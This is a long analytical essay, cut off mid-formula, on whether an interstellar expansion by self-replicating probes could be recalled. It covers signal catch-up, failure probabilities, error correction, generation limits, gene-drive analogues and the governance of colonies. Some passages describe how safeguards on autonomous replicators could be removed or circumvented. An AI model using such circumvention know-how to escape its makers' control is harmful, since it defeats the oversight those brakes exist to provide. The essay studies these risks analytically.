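# Irreversibility and recall in the choice between centralised and decentralised long-run futures

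## What it means to be able to reverse a choice about the long-run future

A civilisation that learns to settle other star systems could expand straight away as many independent groups, each with its own values and rules. Or it could stay under some form of common control, hold back from wide expansion, and decide later whether and how to spread. Philosophers, economists and people who work on space governance (the rules for activity beyond Earth) have long discussed versions of this choice. Much of the argument depends on the suspicion that nobody can reverse an expansion by independent groups once it is under way.

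*Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that if different groups rush to settle beyond Earth on their own, it becomes far harder for all of humanity to agree, whether to prohibit a powerful weapon or to pause for reflection before a step that is hard to reverse. The guide describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, self-sustaining settlements appear over a century or longer, and their founding documents may shape them much as early constitutions shaped some countries. In the fast one, people launch self-replicating probes (often called von Neumann probes), spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. A single burst of launches might then settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, with little chance for the senders to reconsider.

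Several writers conclude that coordination should come before interstellar expansion. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, suggests holding probes back until people have reflected enough to settle the rules the probes will carry. The forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* calls for a ban on interstellar travel until humanity has dealt with galaxy-wide risks and galactic governance. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book on space ethics, opposes any "effectively irreversible" colonisation process until someone has demonstrated robust constraints against suffering. Such processes include self-replicating probes, probes that seed distant planets with microbes, and independent colonies capable of further expansion, but the book leaves settlement within the solar system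 open. These writers fear different things but share an argument about reversibility, which depends on terms that people often use loosely.

### Centralised and decentralised futures

In a centralised future, one decision process can settle the most important questions for the whole civilisation, while in a decentralised future many independent groups act and no common authority can overrule them.

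Both definitions concern authority rather than distance. A civilisation that spans a thousand stars is centralised if all its settlements obey a shared law that none of them can break, while today's Earth is decentralised because it has many sovereign states. A decentralised future can still have law within each society. Forethought uses the phrase "galactic anarchy" for a future in which anyone can found whatever society they like, and compares it with the relations between nation states, which each have a government but have none above them.

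The usual term for the centralised case is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

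*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) lists several forms a singleton could take, including a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, and a stable alliance of leading powers. The least familiar example is a moral code that enforces itself, such as one that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole society's actions, the result is a singleton, even though it has no government in the ordinary sense.

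All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. The EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a looser test in its entry on the term, under which humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

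A singleton can also contain a lot of variety. Bostrom likens it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue quite different goals under one law. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) argues that if better technology removes the costs of coordination, decentralisation keeps two advantages: separate groups try out more things, and local groups know their own conditions best. It then considers whether a singleton could build in both. A federation also counts as centralised if the federal level can overrule its members on the gravest questions. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space risks interplanetary war and totalitarian rule. In reply, Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* recommends stronger planetary and interplanetary government on federal principles.

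Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could steer the evolution of its own inhabitants, but he also warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

Under his definition, a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within its reach. Strictly speaking, then, a centralised civilisation stops being a singleton if it lets even one nearby colony become fully independent. However, several singletons can exist in the same universe if they are too far apart to affect one another.

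### Three kinds of irreversibility

Researchers often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantive use of irreversibility or its opposite. Only about a quarter of those defined the term. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses in writing on sustainable development. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, pointed out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time passes. For choices about the long-run future, we need to distinguish three situations.

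A step is irreversible in what Buhr and colleagues call the categorical sense when nobody can undo it, technically or even in principle. Extinction is the clearest example. In space settlement, the equivalent would be a probe that no signal or pursuer could ever reach.

**Some steps can be undone, but only with great loss of wealth or life, or over a very long time.** In what Buhr and colleagues call the relative sense, a change can be irreversible on human timescales but reversible over longer ones. Two influential studies of climate tipping points in their sample distinguished a "political" horizon of under a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Claims about the long-run future should also specify a timescale. No government in history could have carried out a campaign of a hundred thousand years to bring breakaway colonies back under common law, yet it would be a short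 episode for a civilisation that lasted a billion years. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, and also when something can be done but is not enough. A reunion achieved by interstellar war might well be an example of the second kind.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes agents who shape society in a certain way and go on doing so indefinitely. They could change their views and alter the society, but "it's just that they won't". The essay treats such cases as central to lock-in, which is roughly a sharp and lasting narrowing of the likely outcomes. It also describes how this unwillingness could outlast any one ruler if people who can design their successors give them values that endorse the existing order.

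The right precaution depends on what might prevent a choice from being reversed. If nobody could undo it, the only protection is care before making it. If reversing it would take a lot of resources, a civilisation can set those resources aside in advance. Neither precaution helps if whoever holds power has the means to reverse the choice but is unwilling to use them.

### Recall and recallability

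Recall means stopping or undoing an expansion after launch. The senders can try to do this by sending a message, using a stop built in before launch, or pursuing what they launched. Recallability is the degree to which a launched thing and all its copies can still be stopped, including how long this remains possible and how much effort and resources it would take.

The words "all its copies" make this a demanding standard. If 999 out of 1,000 probes obey an order to halt but the last one can rebuild the fleet, the recall has failed. In his essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that one sustained failure to control colonies, in which some descendants break away and expand aggressively, can cancel every other success. He adds that the problem grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the level of technology.

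The words "until when" matter because a power to reverse may expire. Bostrom imagines such a limit for digital people who alter their own minds. Before the change, the person makes a copy and appoints it as overseer, with authority to reverse the alterations within a set interval if it judges that they were for the worse. The makers of a probe might similarly have a limited time in which they could still stop it easily.

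Stopping an expansion can be very different from undoing it. 80,000 Hours notes that probes might carry what they need to run or recreate human minds. Recalling such a probe before it arrives means switching off a machine. After it arrives, there may be a populated settlement, and the same order would affect people with interests of their own.

Being able to recall a fleet also doesn't settle who may give the order or whether they will. If the people who control the stop signal prefer not to send it, the fleet may never come back. 80,000 Hours lists the rules for instructing automated spacecraft after they have left Earth among the questions that need early thought.

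### The asymmetry argument

The case for coordinating first rests on a claimed difference between the two starting points. In full, it has five premises:

1. A centralised civilisation can later disperse.
2. No one can later bring a dispersed civilisation together.
3. Waiting will teach us something relevant to the choice.
4. Waiting costs little.
5. Someone is able to make everyone wait.

The conclusion is that the civilisation should coordinate first and decide about expansion afterwards.

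Bostrom observes that a singleton could postpone wide colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable, which assumes that expansion would still be possible later. Hanson emphasises how hard it is to keep distant colonies under central control. He expects this to tempt future authorities to ban interstellar colonisation, though he does not recommend a ban. Forethought suggests waiting until technology is near its final level, when people would know better which dangers their rules must guard against. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article on effective altruism strategy, states the general principle that under high uncertainty there is often reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse.

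The conclusion is about the order of events, not whether a centralised future is the better one to end up in. Someone who hopes for a galaxy of independent societies could accept every premise, since under the first premise such a galaxy would still be possible after the wait.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If a centralised civilisation could never disperse, staying together would rule out a decentralised future as firmly as launching rules out a centralised one, and reversibility would favour neither. If a dispersed civilisation could instead reunite whenever it found good reason to, people could reverse expansion and would have no special reason to hold it back.

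These two premises also have to use "can" in the same sense. If a central government "can" permit dispersal merely because it has the ships, but scattered colonies "cannot" reunite because they would be unwilling or would find it very expensive, the colonies are being held to a stricter test. If unwillingness counts as irreversibility for the colonies, it has to count for the central government as well. On a more modest version of the argument, moving from central control to dispersal is only much easier than moving back, which is a weaker reason to wait.

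The third premise is the reason an open choice has value. Sunstein describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. If no information arrives that could change the decision, the civilisation bears the burden of precaution and later makes the same choice it would have made at the start.

Keeping a choice reversible can also mean giving up too much. "Costs little" has to mean little compared with what the civilisation stands to gain from deciding better, so the acceptable loss depends on how valuable the lesson is. Without some such limit on the loss, the first three premises are compatible with expanding at once.

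Finally, advice to wait is useful only if someone can carry it out. 80,000 Hours says that serious delays sometimes require more agreement than is feasible between countries and companies, each of which has incentives to press ahead. If even one group that can launch self-replicating probes does not wait, the expansion begins anyway, and the groups that held back give up their part in it without keeping the choice open for anyone.

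## Why a launched self-replicating expansion is hard to call back

The asymmetry argument assumes that no one can later bring a dispersed civilisation together. Self-replicating probes best support this assumption, because they keep spreading without further help from their senders. To recall them by message, the senders have to get an order to every probe and every copy, and every machine has to stop. Speed and distance determine whether the order arrives, and even if it does, copying errors or tampering could keep a machine from stopping.

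### Catching up with a probe

Suppose a probe leaves home at a steady speed v, and T years later the senders change their minds and transmit an order to stop. By then the probe has a lead of vT. The order travels at the speed of light, c, so it closes the gap at a rate of c − v and catches the probe after a further

t = vT/(c − v).

The table shows what happens if the senders take ten years to change their minds. The last column gives the latest time they could send an order that would reach a star ten light years away before the probe does.

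| Probe speed | Further years until the order catches the probe | Distance from home when it does | Deadline for beating the probe to a star 10 light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 10 | 10 light years | 10 years after launch |
| 0.9c | 90 | 90 light years | 1.1 years after launch |
| 0.99c | 990 | 990 light years | 37 days after launch |

Raising a probe's speed from 0.9c to 0.99c makes it only a tenth faster, but a recall order sent at light speed then gains on it ten times more slowly. At these speeds the probe will usually have reached its target and started building long before the order catches up. To reach a target D light years away before the probe does, the order must be sent within D(1/v − 1) years of launch, where v is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The senders therefore have longer to recall a probe bound for a more distant target. If a probe travels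 at 0.99c to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, they have about 25,000 years to send the order.

All this assumes that the probe keeps monitoring for signals and that the transmitter is powerful and well aimed. At 0.99c, the signal would also reach the probe at about a fourteenth of its original frequency, so the receiver would have to allow for the shift.

When probes stop to build copies, the frontier of the expansion moves at an average speed, w, that includes the stops. Suppose each hop covers 10 light years at 0.5c and each stop takes 100 years. The frontier then advances 10 light years every 120 years, or about 0.083c. If the senders wait a century before transmitting the order, the formula (with w in place of v) gives about nine years for the order to catch the frontier. It actually takes ten, because the probe is at its first star, 10 light years away. The order arrives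 a decade before the probe sends out copies, so the senders can reconsider for a century and still have only the original machine to stop.

Estimates of the building time vary widely. Engineer Robert Freitas's 1980 probe design would have needed 500 years to replicate, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects a few years at most, with flights of about a century at 0.1c. If both kinds of probe made 10-light-year hops at that speed, an order sent a thousand years late would catch the frontier in about 17 years with Freitas's building time and in a little over a century with Ellery's.

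However, this depends on the probes hopping from star to star, which they may not need to do. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a probe can coast to a distant galaxy about as easily as to a near one, mainly with a longer wait between speeding up and slowing down. In their plan, two or three stages of launches are enough to settle every reachable star. The frontier then moves at almost the full speed of the probes, so the slow averages above no longer apply.

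They also calculate how little energy the launch would take. In their scenario, machines dismantle Mercury over about 31 years to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors capture a third of the Sun's output, and launchers convert half of that into the probes' kinetic energy. The civilisation then sends a pair of 15-tonne fusion-powered probes to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. The self-replicating part of each probe weighs only 30 grams, and nearly all the rest is fuel for braking on arrival. Launching all the probes takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which the swarm supplies in six hours.

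The result depends heavily on the replicator's design. With a 500-tonne replicator like Freitas's, the same launch would use the swarm's output for about 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the plan. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, it would become difficult to reach beyond our small group of galaxies.

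Even so, a civilisation spread over a few star systems could make such launches using a small surplus of resources, so a launch might be over before most people had heard of it. The delay T would then include the time they took to notice, argue and agree on a recall order.

### Galaxies that can never report back

The accelerating expansion of the universe also hinders recall between galaxies. A light signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.6 billion light years. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, counts both travel and messages against this distance.

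A probe that flies at speed v to a galaxy at distance R uses R/v of the budget, which is how far light could have gone in the same time. (Distances here are present-day ones, which factor out the later stretching of space.) Each one-way signal between the new colony and home then uses another R. If R_max is the whole budget, the farthest colony that can exchange n signals with home lies where

R/v + nR = R_max.

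It follows that the fraction of the civilisation's final volume that can exchange at least n signals with home is 1/(1 + nv)³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. If the expansion moves faster than about 0.26c, more than half of the final volume can never send a signal home. As the expansion speed approaches the speed of light, this share rises to seven eighths. Olson compares settling such places, as seen from home, to settling the inside of a black hole.

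This limit applies to signals *from* the colonies. An order sent from home without waiting for news can travel much farther. By the same calculation, if the probes moved at 0.99c, their senders could wait roughly 160 million years and still get an order to every galaxy the probes would ever reach, although the order would arrive in the nearer galaxies up to 160 million years after the probes did.

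The home civilisation would send such an order without knowing the state of the colony. To correct a colony that has gone wrong, it needs two signals, a report from the colony and a reply. With n = 2, Olson's formula puts more than half of the final volume beyond correction at any speed above about 0.13c, and 26/27 of it close to the speed of light. These figures assume that the colony reports as soon as it exists. If the trouble starts a billion years later, the share beyond correction is larger.

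None of this applies inside the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, because gravity holds it together against the expansion of the universe. Just outside it, communication is slow but possible. We could exchange about 2,770 one-way signals with the nearest large galaxy beyond the group, about 6 million light years away, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

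An expansion is hard to recall for different reasons at different scales. Across most of the volume of a fast intergalactic expansion, physics rules out any response to what the colonies do. Within our galaxy, an order can always arrive eventually, though it may take up to 100,000 years to cross from one side to the other.

### Why one failure is enough

Suppose the order does reach every machine. If each of N machines has an independent chance p of failing to stop, the chance that at least one of them fails is

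1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a million machines has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. This probability depends mainly on the number of machines multiplied by the failure rate, so a failure is likely even with very reliable machines if there are enough of them.

Self-replication makes N grow quickly. If every machine builds two copies in each generation and keeps working, the population triples each time. After ten generations there are about 59,000 machines, and if each has a one-in-a-million chance p of failing, the chance that at least one ignores the order is 6%. Three generations later there are 1.6 million machines and the chance is 80%. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce about 424 billion machines, enough for the whole galaxy. To keep the chance of any failure among that many below 1%, p would have to be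 about two in a hundred trillion.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often share a cause. If any flaw in the receiver is common to every probe, the fleet might well have a good chance of stopping completely, but if the recall fails, it will fail for all the probes at once.

Once the machines that obey the recall have stopped building, every new machine descends from the one that did not stop. After thirteen generations, that machine has more than 1.5 million descendants.

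Whether the descendants will also ignore the order depends on what went wrong. If radiation broke one probe's receiver but left its blueprint intact, its copies will have working receivers, and repeating the order will stop them. If the fault is in the blueprint, the copies inherit it, and repeating the order won't stop them. Each new order shuts down the machines that still respond and leaves the raw materials to those that don't, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria behind. Biologists who design gene drives, genetic elements that spread themselves through wild populations, have a similar worry.

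### The dispute over whether anyone should build them

The argument about trusting such machines grew out of a debate about whether aliens exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually build self-replicating probes, which would fill the galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. Because we see none, he concluded that no such species exists.

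Tipler expected the probes to stay under their makers' direction. *More Recent Developments*, a book chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his remark that a probe cannot become obsolete, because its makers can radio it instructions to build the latest devices after it arrives.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman disagreed, arguing in a 1983 paper that the probes are too much like viruses for anyone sensible to build, since they would endanger their makers and any other species they met (summarised in Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, 2012). On this view, we see no probes because every advanced civilisation has recognised the danger. Sagan and Newman also assumed that the probes would copy themselves much faster than Tipler had supposed, which made the danger look greater.

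The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a related point a year earlier in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a set of readers' letters to *Physics Today* in response to Tipler. Benford wrote that self-replicating probes would mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees perfect copying and cosmic rays would steadily alter the blueprint. Mutated probes might compete with their makers for raw materials or even return and attack them. Benford thought a wise society would either not launch the probes or keep them within perhaps a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years).

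The Sagan–Newman argument explains the empty sky only if every civilisation, and every faction within it, holds back from launching self-replicating machines. Armstrong and Sandberg object that people vary too much for this, and they name groups who would probably launch if they could, from space enthusiasts to some religious movements. Ellery thinks the machines would be too useful for anyone to renounce.

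These objections suggest that somebody will launch even if the danger is real, which would make expansion harder to keep reversible. They do not show that the probes would be safe. For a civilisation deciding whether to launch, the important question is Benford's question of whether engineers can prevent the copies from changing.

### Preventing accidental change

Ellery thinks designers can keep a self-replicating machine's instructions from changing. They can store several copies of the blueprint and take a majority vote on each bit. They can also add an error-correcting code, which uses extra bits to let the machine find and repair damage. Ellery discusses the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of content in a block of 24 and can correct any three errors in the block. Ellery would also put the control programs in read-only memory, so that the machine cannot alter them by learning.

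Storing several copies of the blueprint and taking a majority vote on each bit can prevent nearly all copying errors. As a rough calculation, suppose the blueprint has 10 billion bits, there are 424 billion machines, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a replication. With five copies, about 42,000 wrong bits would still get through across the whole fleet. With nine, the chance that even one gets through is about one in two million.

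Benford's claim looks too pessimistic about random copying errors. No template is perfect, but one can be accurate enough for a fleet that needs only a few dozen generations. Ellery adds that most mutations would break a machine, because machines tolerate errors much less well than living things do.

The calculation assumes that the nine copies fail independently, which they might not. A burst of radiation could damage them all, or the circuit that counts the votes could break. Error correction also doesn't help if the original design was wrong, because it will preserve the mistake in every copy.

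Encryption is another safeguard. The designer can scramble the blueprint so that changing a single bit garbles a whole section, and can attach a digital signature, a check value that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The machine then builds only from blueprints with a matching signature, so a small mutation that might have produced a working machine that does not follow its instructions produces nothing. A signature also protects the radio link that Tipler had in mind, because a probe that accepts new instructions from home might also accept them from an impostor if it cannot verify the sender.

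The weak point is the circuit that checks signatures, because a fault there could let anything through. Someone who captures a probe also doesn't need to forge a signature if they can replace that circuit with one that always approves. The probe must also carry the means to decrypt its blueprint, since it has to read the blueprint to use it.

### Limiting how far the copying can go

Designers can also accept that some machines will go wrong, and build in a limit on how many descendants any machine can have, which works without a message from home.

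Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, borrows a limit on copying from living cells. Our chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that shorten each time a cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery proposes storing a probe's blueprint in magnetic core memory, an old, radiation-resistant technology that keeps each bit in a small magnetised ring. Next to the blueprint is a tail of blank memory cells, one for each generation the designers will allow. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one memory cell from its tail, then gives its offspring the same shortened tail. Once the tail is gone, the copying stops. Ellery prefers this to a software counter because a physical change is harder to undo by accident.

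Ellery considers the counter reliable if each machine makes one copy per generation. Two copies require a second counter, and if that one malfunctions, the machine may go on copying without limit. Similarly, cells in most cancers switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which lets them keep dividing. As a last resort, Ellery adds a stored computer virus. If a machine starts a third copy, the virus activates and rewrites the machine's neural networks so that they can no longer do useful work. In an accompanying editorial, *The prospect of von neumann probes*, Ellery writes that protection against runaway copying needs several layers, some of them still unexplored.

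If the hops are short, a limit on generations also limits distance. With hops of 10 light years, 24 generations could get at most 240 light years from home, a range that contains roughly 230,000 stars. About a hundred generations would fill the neighbourhood Benford had in mind. But a generation limit would barely constrain the kind of expansion Armstrong and Sandberg describe, which needs only two or three generations to reach everything. Designers would instead have to limit how many copies each machine makes, and a tight limit would defeat the purpose of the launch.

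Another way to limit copying is to build machines that depend on something they cannot make. On the Moon, operators could stop a runaway factory by cutting off materials it gets from a central supply. Ellery says this would not work for interstellar probes, since nobody is supplying them. But a probe could carry a limited stock of such materials.

A self-replicating expansion might have no choice but to depend on home for some of its parts. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that full self-copying is much harder than people assume. A 1980 NASA study had expected a factory to make about 90–96% of its own parts and receive the rest, which engineers call "vitamins", from home. Marinko points out that these remaining parts are the hardest to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation. Even a furnace needs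 a heat-resistant lining made in another furnace.

Alex Tolley, a reader of Marinko's article, suggested getting round the problem with a "mother-factory" that would travel from star to star and use local material to build probes that cannot replicate. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko replies that such a ship would still have to carry the parts it cannot make, and would stop when they ran out. If it carried 10 tonnes of these parts and used 100 kilograms per probe, it could build 100 probes.

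Marinko offers this as a point about feasibility, but it would also make recall much easier. If a mother-factory built a million probes, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of ignoring an order to stop, there would be a 63% chance that at least one ignored it. But that probe could not copy itself, so the damage would end with it. The senders would mainly have to worry about the few ships that can build others.

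The natural limit that Marinko describes slows expansion, since one ship visiting stars in turn covers far less ground than a population that triples. The limit also disappears if a later ship brings more parts, or if the machines become complete self-replicators that can make the missing parts from local rock. Ellery is working towards that ability, with 3D-printed electric motors and simpler electronics that a factory could make from lunar or asteroid material.

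Designers could also make each machine stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, so that a lost signal would halt the expansion. But the permission would take years to travel even between neighbouring stars, and if the home civilisation collapsed or stopped transmitting, the machines would stop, along with everything that depended on them.

### Deliberate removal

All these brakes work best against accidents and are much weaker against people who want to remove them. Before launch, a group that wants an unstoppable fleet can leave out the counter, pack more of the scarce parts, or sign its own blueprint with its own key. After launch, the machines themselves can make the parts needed to get around the brakes. Ellery notes that a self-replicating probe could build any other device, which would include a new tail of memory cells.

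This changes how we should read the formula for the chance of at least one failure. Engineers can almost eliminate random faults by adding copies and checks, but they can't do the same for the chance that someone, in one of a thousand settlements over ten thousand years, decides that the limit is unjust or inconvenient. Those who remove it gain an advantage, because their machines can keep spreading after everyone else's have stopped. The brakes therefore protect a civilisation only if every group that can launch installs them and leaves them in place, and someone would have to enforce that.

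### Sending machines to stop machines

If messages and built-in brakes fail, the senders could chase the probes. A pursuer that leaves T years after a probe catches it in vT/(u − v) years, where u is the pursuer's speed and v is the probe's. This is the earlier formula with a slower messenger. With a ten-year delay, a pursuer at 0.8c catches a probe at 0.5c in about 17 years, and one at 0.99c catches a probe at 0.9c in a century. A pursuer as fast as the probe catches up only when the probe stops.

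A pursuer also has to know where the probe went. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a group, perhaps criminal or oppressed, that flees towards the edge of the reachable universe at close to the speed of light. By the time anyone works out the direction, the expansion of space may have made the chase hopeless. Fugitives could also leave in every direction and rely on some getting through. Even within one galaxy, a pursuer may struggle because a fast-moving frontier can use up the resources needed to follow it.

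Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that an authority determined to prevent escape would do best to send "police probes" across most of the universe before anyone else got there. The probes would stay in place, perhaps doing nothing unless someone tried to settle without permission. This might well work, but it would require the authority to launch a huge self-replicating expansion of its own. If the authority later doubted the instructions it had given the probes, it would face every problem described above.

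Some people have hoped that self-replicating probes would keep one another in check. Three of Tipler's correspondents, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, predicted that probes would eventually start to cannibalise each other, since another probe is a richer source of parts than raw rock. The astronomer Duncan Forgan later modelled a galaxy in which some probes had mutated into predators. Ellery reports that the predator and prey populations rose and fell for a while and then settled, with large numbers of prey still spreading. Predators that depend on their prey would be expected to leave survivors, because they run short of food before they have eaten everything. Purpose-built hunters that fed on asteroids instead could keep going until the last target was gone, but they would have to be at least as numerous, capable and reliable as the machines they hunted.

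### Ruling distant settlements

Once a probe has built a home for people, recall depends on governing the settlement. Distance makes it harder for a government to find out what is happening there, decide what to do, and enforce its decision. A government that sends a question to a settlement 50 light years away, which is close by galactic standards, waits a century for the answer. Any instruction based on that answer will be at least another 50 years out of date when it arrives.

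Force is slower still. Suppose the settlement declares independence and the home government sends a fleet at 0.1c as soon as it hears. The news takes 50 years to arrive and the fleet takes another 500 to reach the settlement. If the settlement's economy grows by only 1% a year, it will be nearly 240 times as large by then as it was at independence. The home government would have to plan for an opponent it could not observe and persuade twenty generations of citizens that the campaign was still worthwhile. The settlers would be defending their home and could use all the resources of their star system to do it.

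The settlers also control their own receivers. An engineer can design a probe to stop when it gets the right signal, but settlers can refuse the same order. They may have good reasons to, especially if the government that sent it has changed beyond recognition since their ancestors left.

Armstrong and Sandberg, however, expect an expansion to be easier to control from the centre if only one or two steps of settlement separate every colony from the original culture. Values would have less opportunity to drift than in an expansion that passes through hundreds of generations of colonies. This is plausible for the moment of arrival, when every colony is running on instructions from the same source, but less convincing for the millions of years afterwards, when each colony would develop by itself. Olson also points out that an expansion will continue without shared values as long as the people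 or machines in each galaxy have some reason of their own to settle the next one.

Central control might still survive if every probe carried the law and some means of enforcing it on the spot, since the delay in messages from home would then matter much less. But the senders would have to decide on that law before the launch, and they would find it just as hard to recall as the probes.

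## Self-spreading organisms released on Earth

Nobody has launched a self-replicating probe, but people have released many living things that copy themselves. Some releases ended as soon as people stopped adding to them, while others spread across a continent. Biologists have also designed organisms that should stop spreading on their own, which gives some evidence on whether designers can make something recallable before releasing it.

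### Sterile insects

Sterile insects are the easiest to recall because they leave no descendants. A factory breeds and sterilises large numbers of a pest, and aircraft release the males over the affected area. Wild females that mate with them have no viable offspring, so the wild population shrinks. If anything goes wrong, the operators can stop the flights, and the last released insects soon die.

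In the 1960s, the United States eradicated the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, by releasing sterile flies. The screwworm returned in June 2026, in a South Texas calf. Officials recorded three new infestations in September and more than 90 in November, by which time the fly had spread through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Marfa Public Radio, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, 2026). Two factories, in Panama and Mexico, produce about 200 million sterile flies a week. Experts think eradication would take 500 to 700 million a week (HPPR, *As New World screwworm reaches Texas*, 2026). A Texas factory under construction should eventually add up to 300 million (KERA News, *Here’s what officials are doing to stop the spread*, 2026), which would only just meet the lower estimate. Sterile flies are easy to recall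 because they die without leaving offspring, so people must keep producing them for as long as the pest can return.

Singapore uses a similar method against dengue. It releases male mosquitoes that carry the bacterium *Wolbachia*. When these males mate with uninfected females, the eggs do not hatch. ScienceBlog's *Singapore fought dengue by releasing more mosquitoes* describes a trial in which workers released males twice a week for about two years. Traps in the treated neighbourhoods caught about a seventh as many female mosquitoes as traps elsewhere. The method is easy to stop only if the operators release no females. Infected females can breed with infected males, so a few released by accident might start an infected population.

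### Gene drives that run down

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half, so it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Many designs use CRISPR, a gene-editing system. When an animal inherits such a drive from only one parent, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell often repairs the cut using the drive-carrying chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome. Nearly all the animal's offspring can then inherit the drive.

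A gene drive that carries everything it needs to keep spreading is a problem for anyone who wants only a local effect. New Zealand, for example, plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warn that a self-sustaining drive could accidentally spread to other countries.

A "daisy-chain" gene drive splits its machinery into separate elements, each of which copies only the next. In a three-element chain, C copies B, B copies A, and A carries the trait the designers want to spread. Nothing copies C, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it, and natural selection gradually removes it. Without C, B stops spreading and declines, and then A does the same.

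To estimate roughly how much this slows the spread, suppose each carrier mates with a wild animal and has two surviving offspring, copying always works, and the elements do no harm. After ten generations, one carrier of a self-sustaining drive has 1,024 descendants that carry it, while one carrier of the three-element chain has only 56 descendants with the trait. After twenty generations, the figures are about a million for the self-sustaining drive and 211 for the chain.

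Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, modelled five equally large populations in a row, with 1% gene flow between neighbours. They assumed a release of 15% into the first population, copying that worked 80% of the time, and a trait that reduced its carriers' fitness by 10%. The trait reached nearly every animal in the first population. Its frequency peaked at about 80% in the second and 20% in the third, and was negligible in the last two, whereas a self-sustaining drive took over all five.

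Designers can extend a drive's reach by adding links to the chain. If copying succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of six or seven elements could spread from an initial release of 1% to 99% of a population in under 20 generations. But each added link makes it harder to confine the trait to its target area.

A daisy chain, like a probe with the generation limit Ellery proposed, stops without a message from its makers, but a copying accident could remove the limit. If the DNA that directs the cutting moves from an early element to a later one, the chain can close into what Noble and colleagues call a "necklace", which sustains itself and could spread worldwide. Such accidents are more likely when the elements contain similar sequences. The team therefore tested dozens of variants in human cells and found 15 that differed enough and still worked, sufficient for a chain of up to five elements. They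 have yet to show that such a chain stays intact in a large animal population. In 2020, the European Food Safety Authority still described daisy chains as theoretical in its *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*.

The trait may also stay in an isolated population indefinitely after the chain is gone, if the mutations that resist it harm animals more than the trait does. The trait fades more reliably where wild animals keep arriving from elsewhere.

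### Drives that need a threshold

A threshold drive spreads only if enough of the population carries it at the start, typically about half. In one common design, offspring of mixed parentage do badly. The rarer type mates mostly with the other type, so a larger share of its offspring are unfit and it becomes rarer still. If a few engineered animals reach a neighbouring population, they are a small minority there and the drive dies out.

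The threshold also works in reverse, so people can remove the drive by releasing enough wild animals to put the engineered ones in the minority. If each of the drive's two components reduces fitness by 5%, *Modeling the mutation and reversal of engineered underdominance gene drives* estimates that removal requires releasing about 1.75 times the whole wild population.

de Haas, Kläy and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling daisy quorum drive*, studied a drive that starts as a daisy chain and later turns into a threshold drive. The aim is to avoid a trade-off between the two. A drive that can start from a few animals is easy to introduce, but for the same reason it easily spreads beyond its target.

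### Drives that sustain themselves

A self-sustaining drive tends to spread from low numbers if

f(1 + P) > 1,
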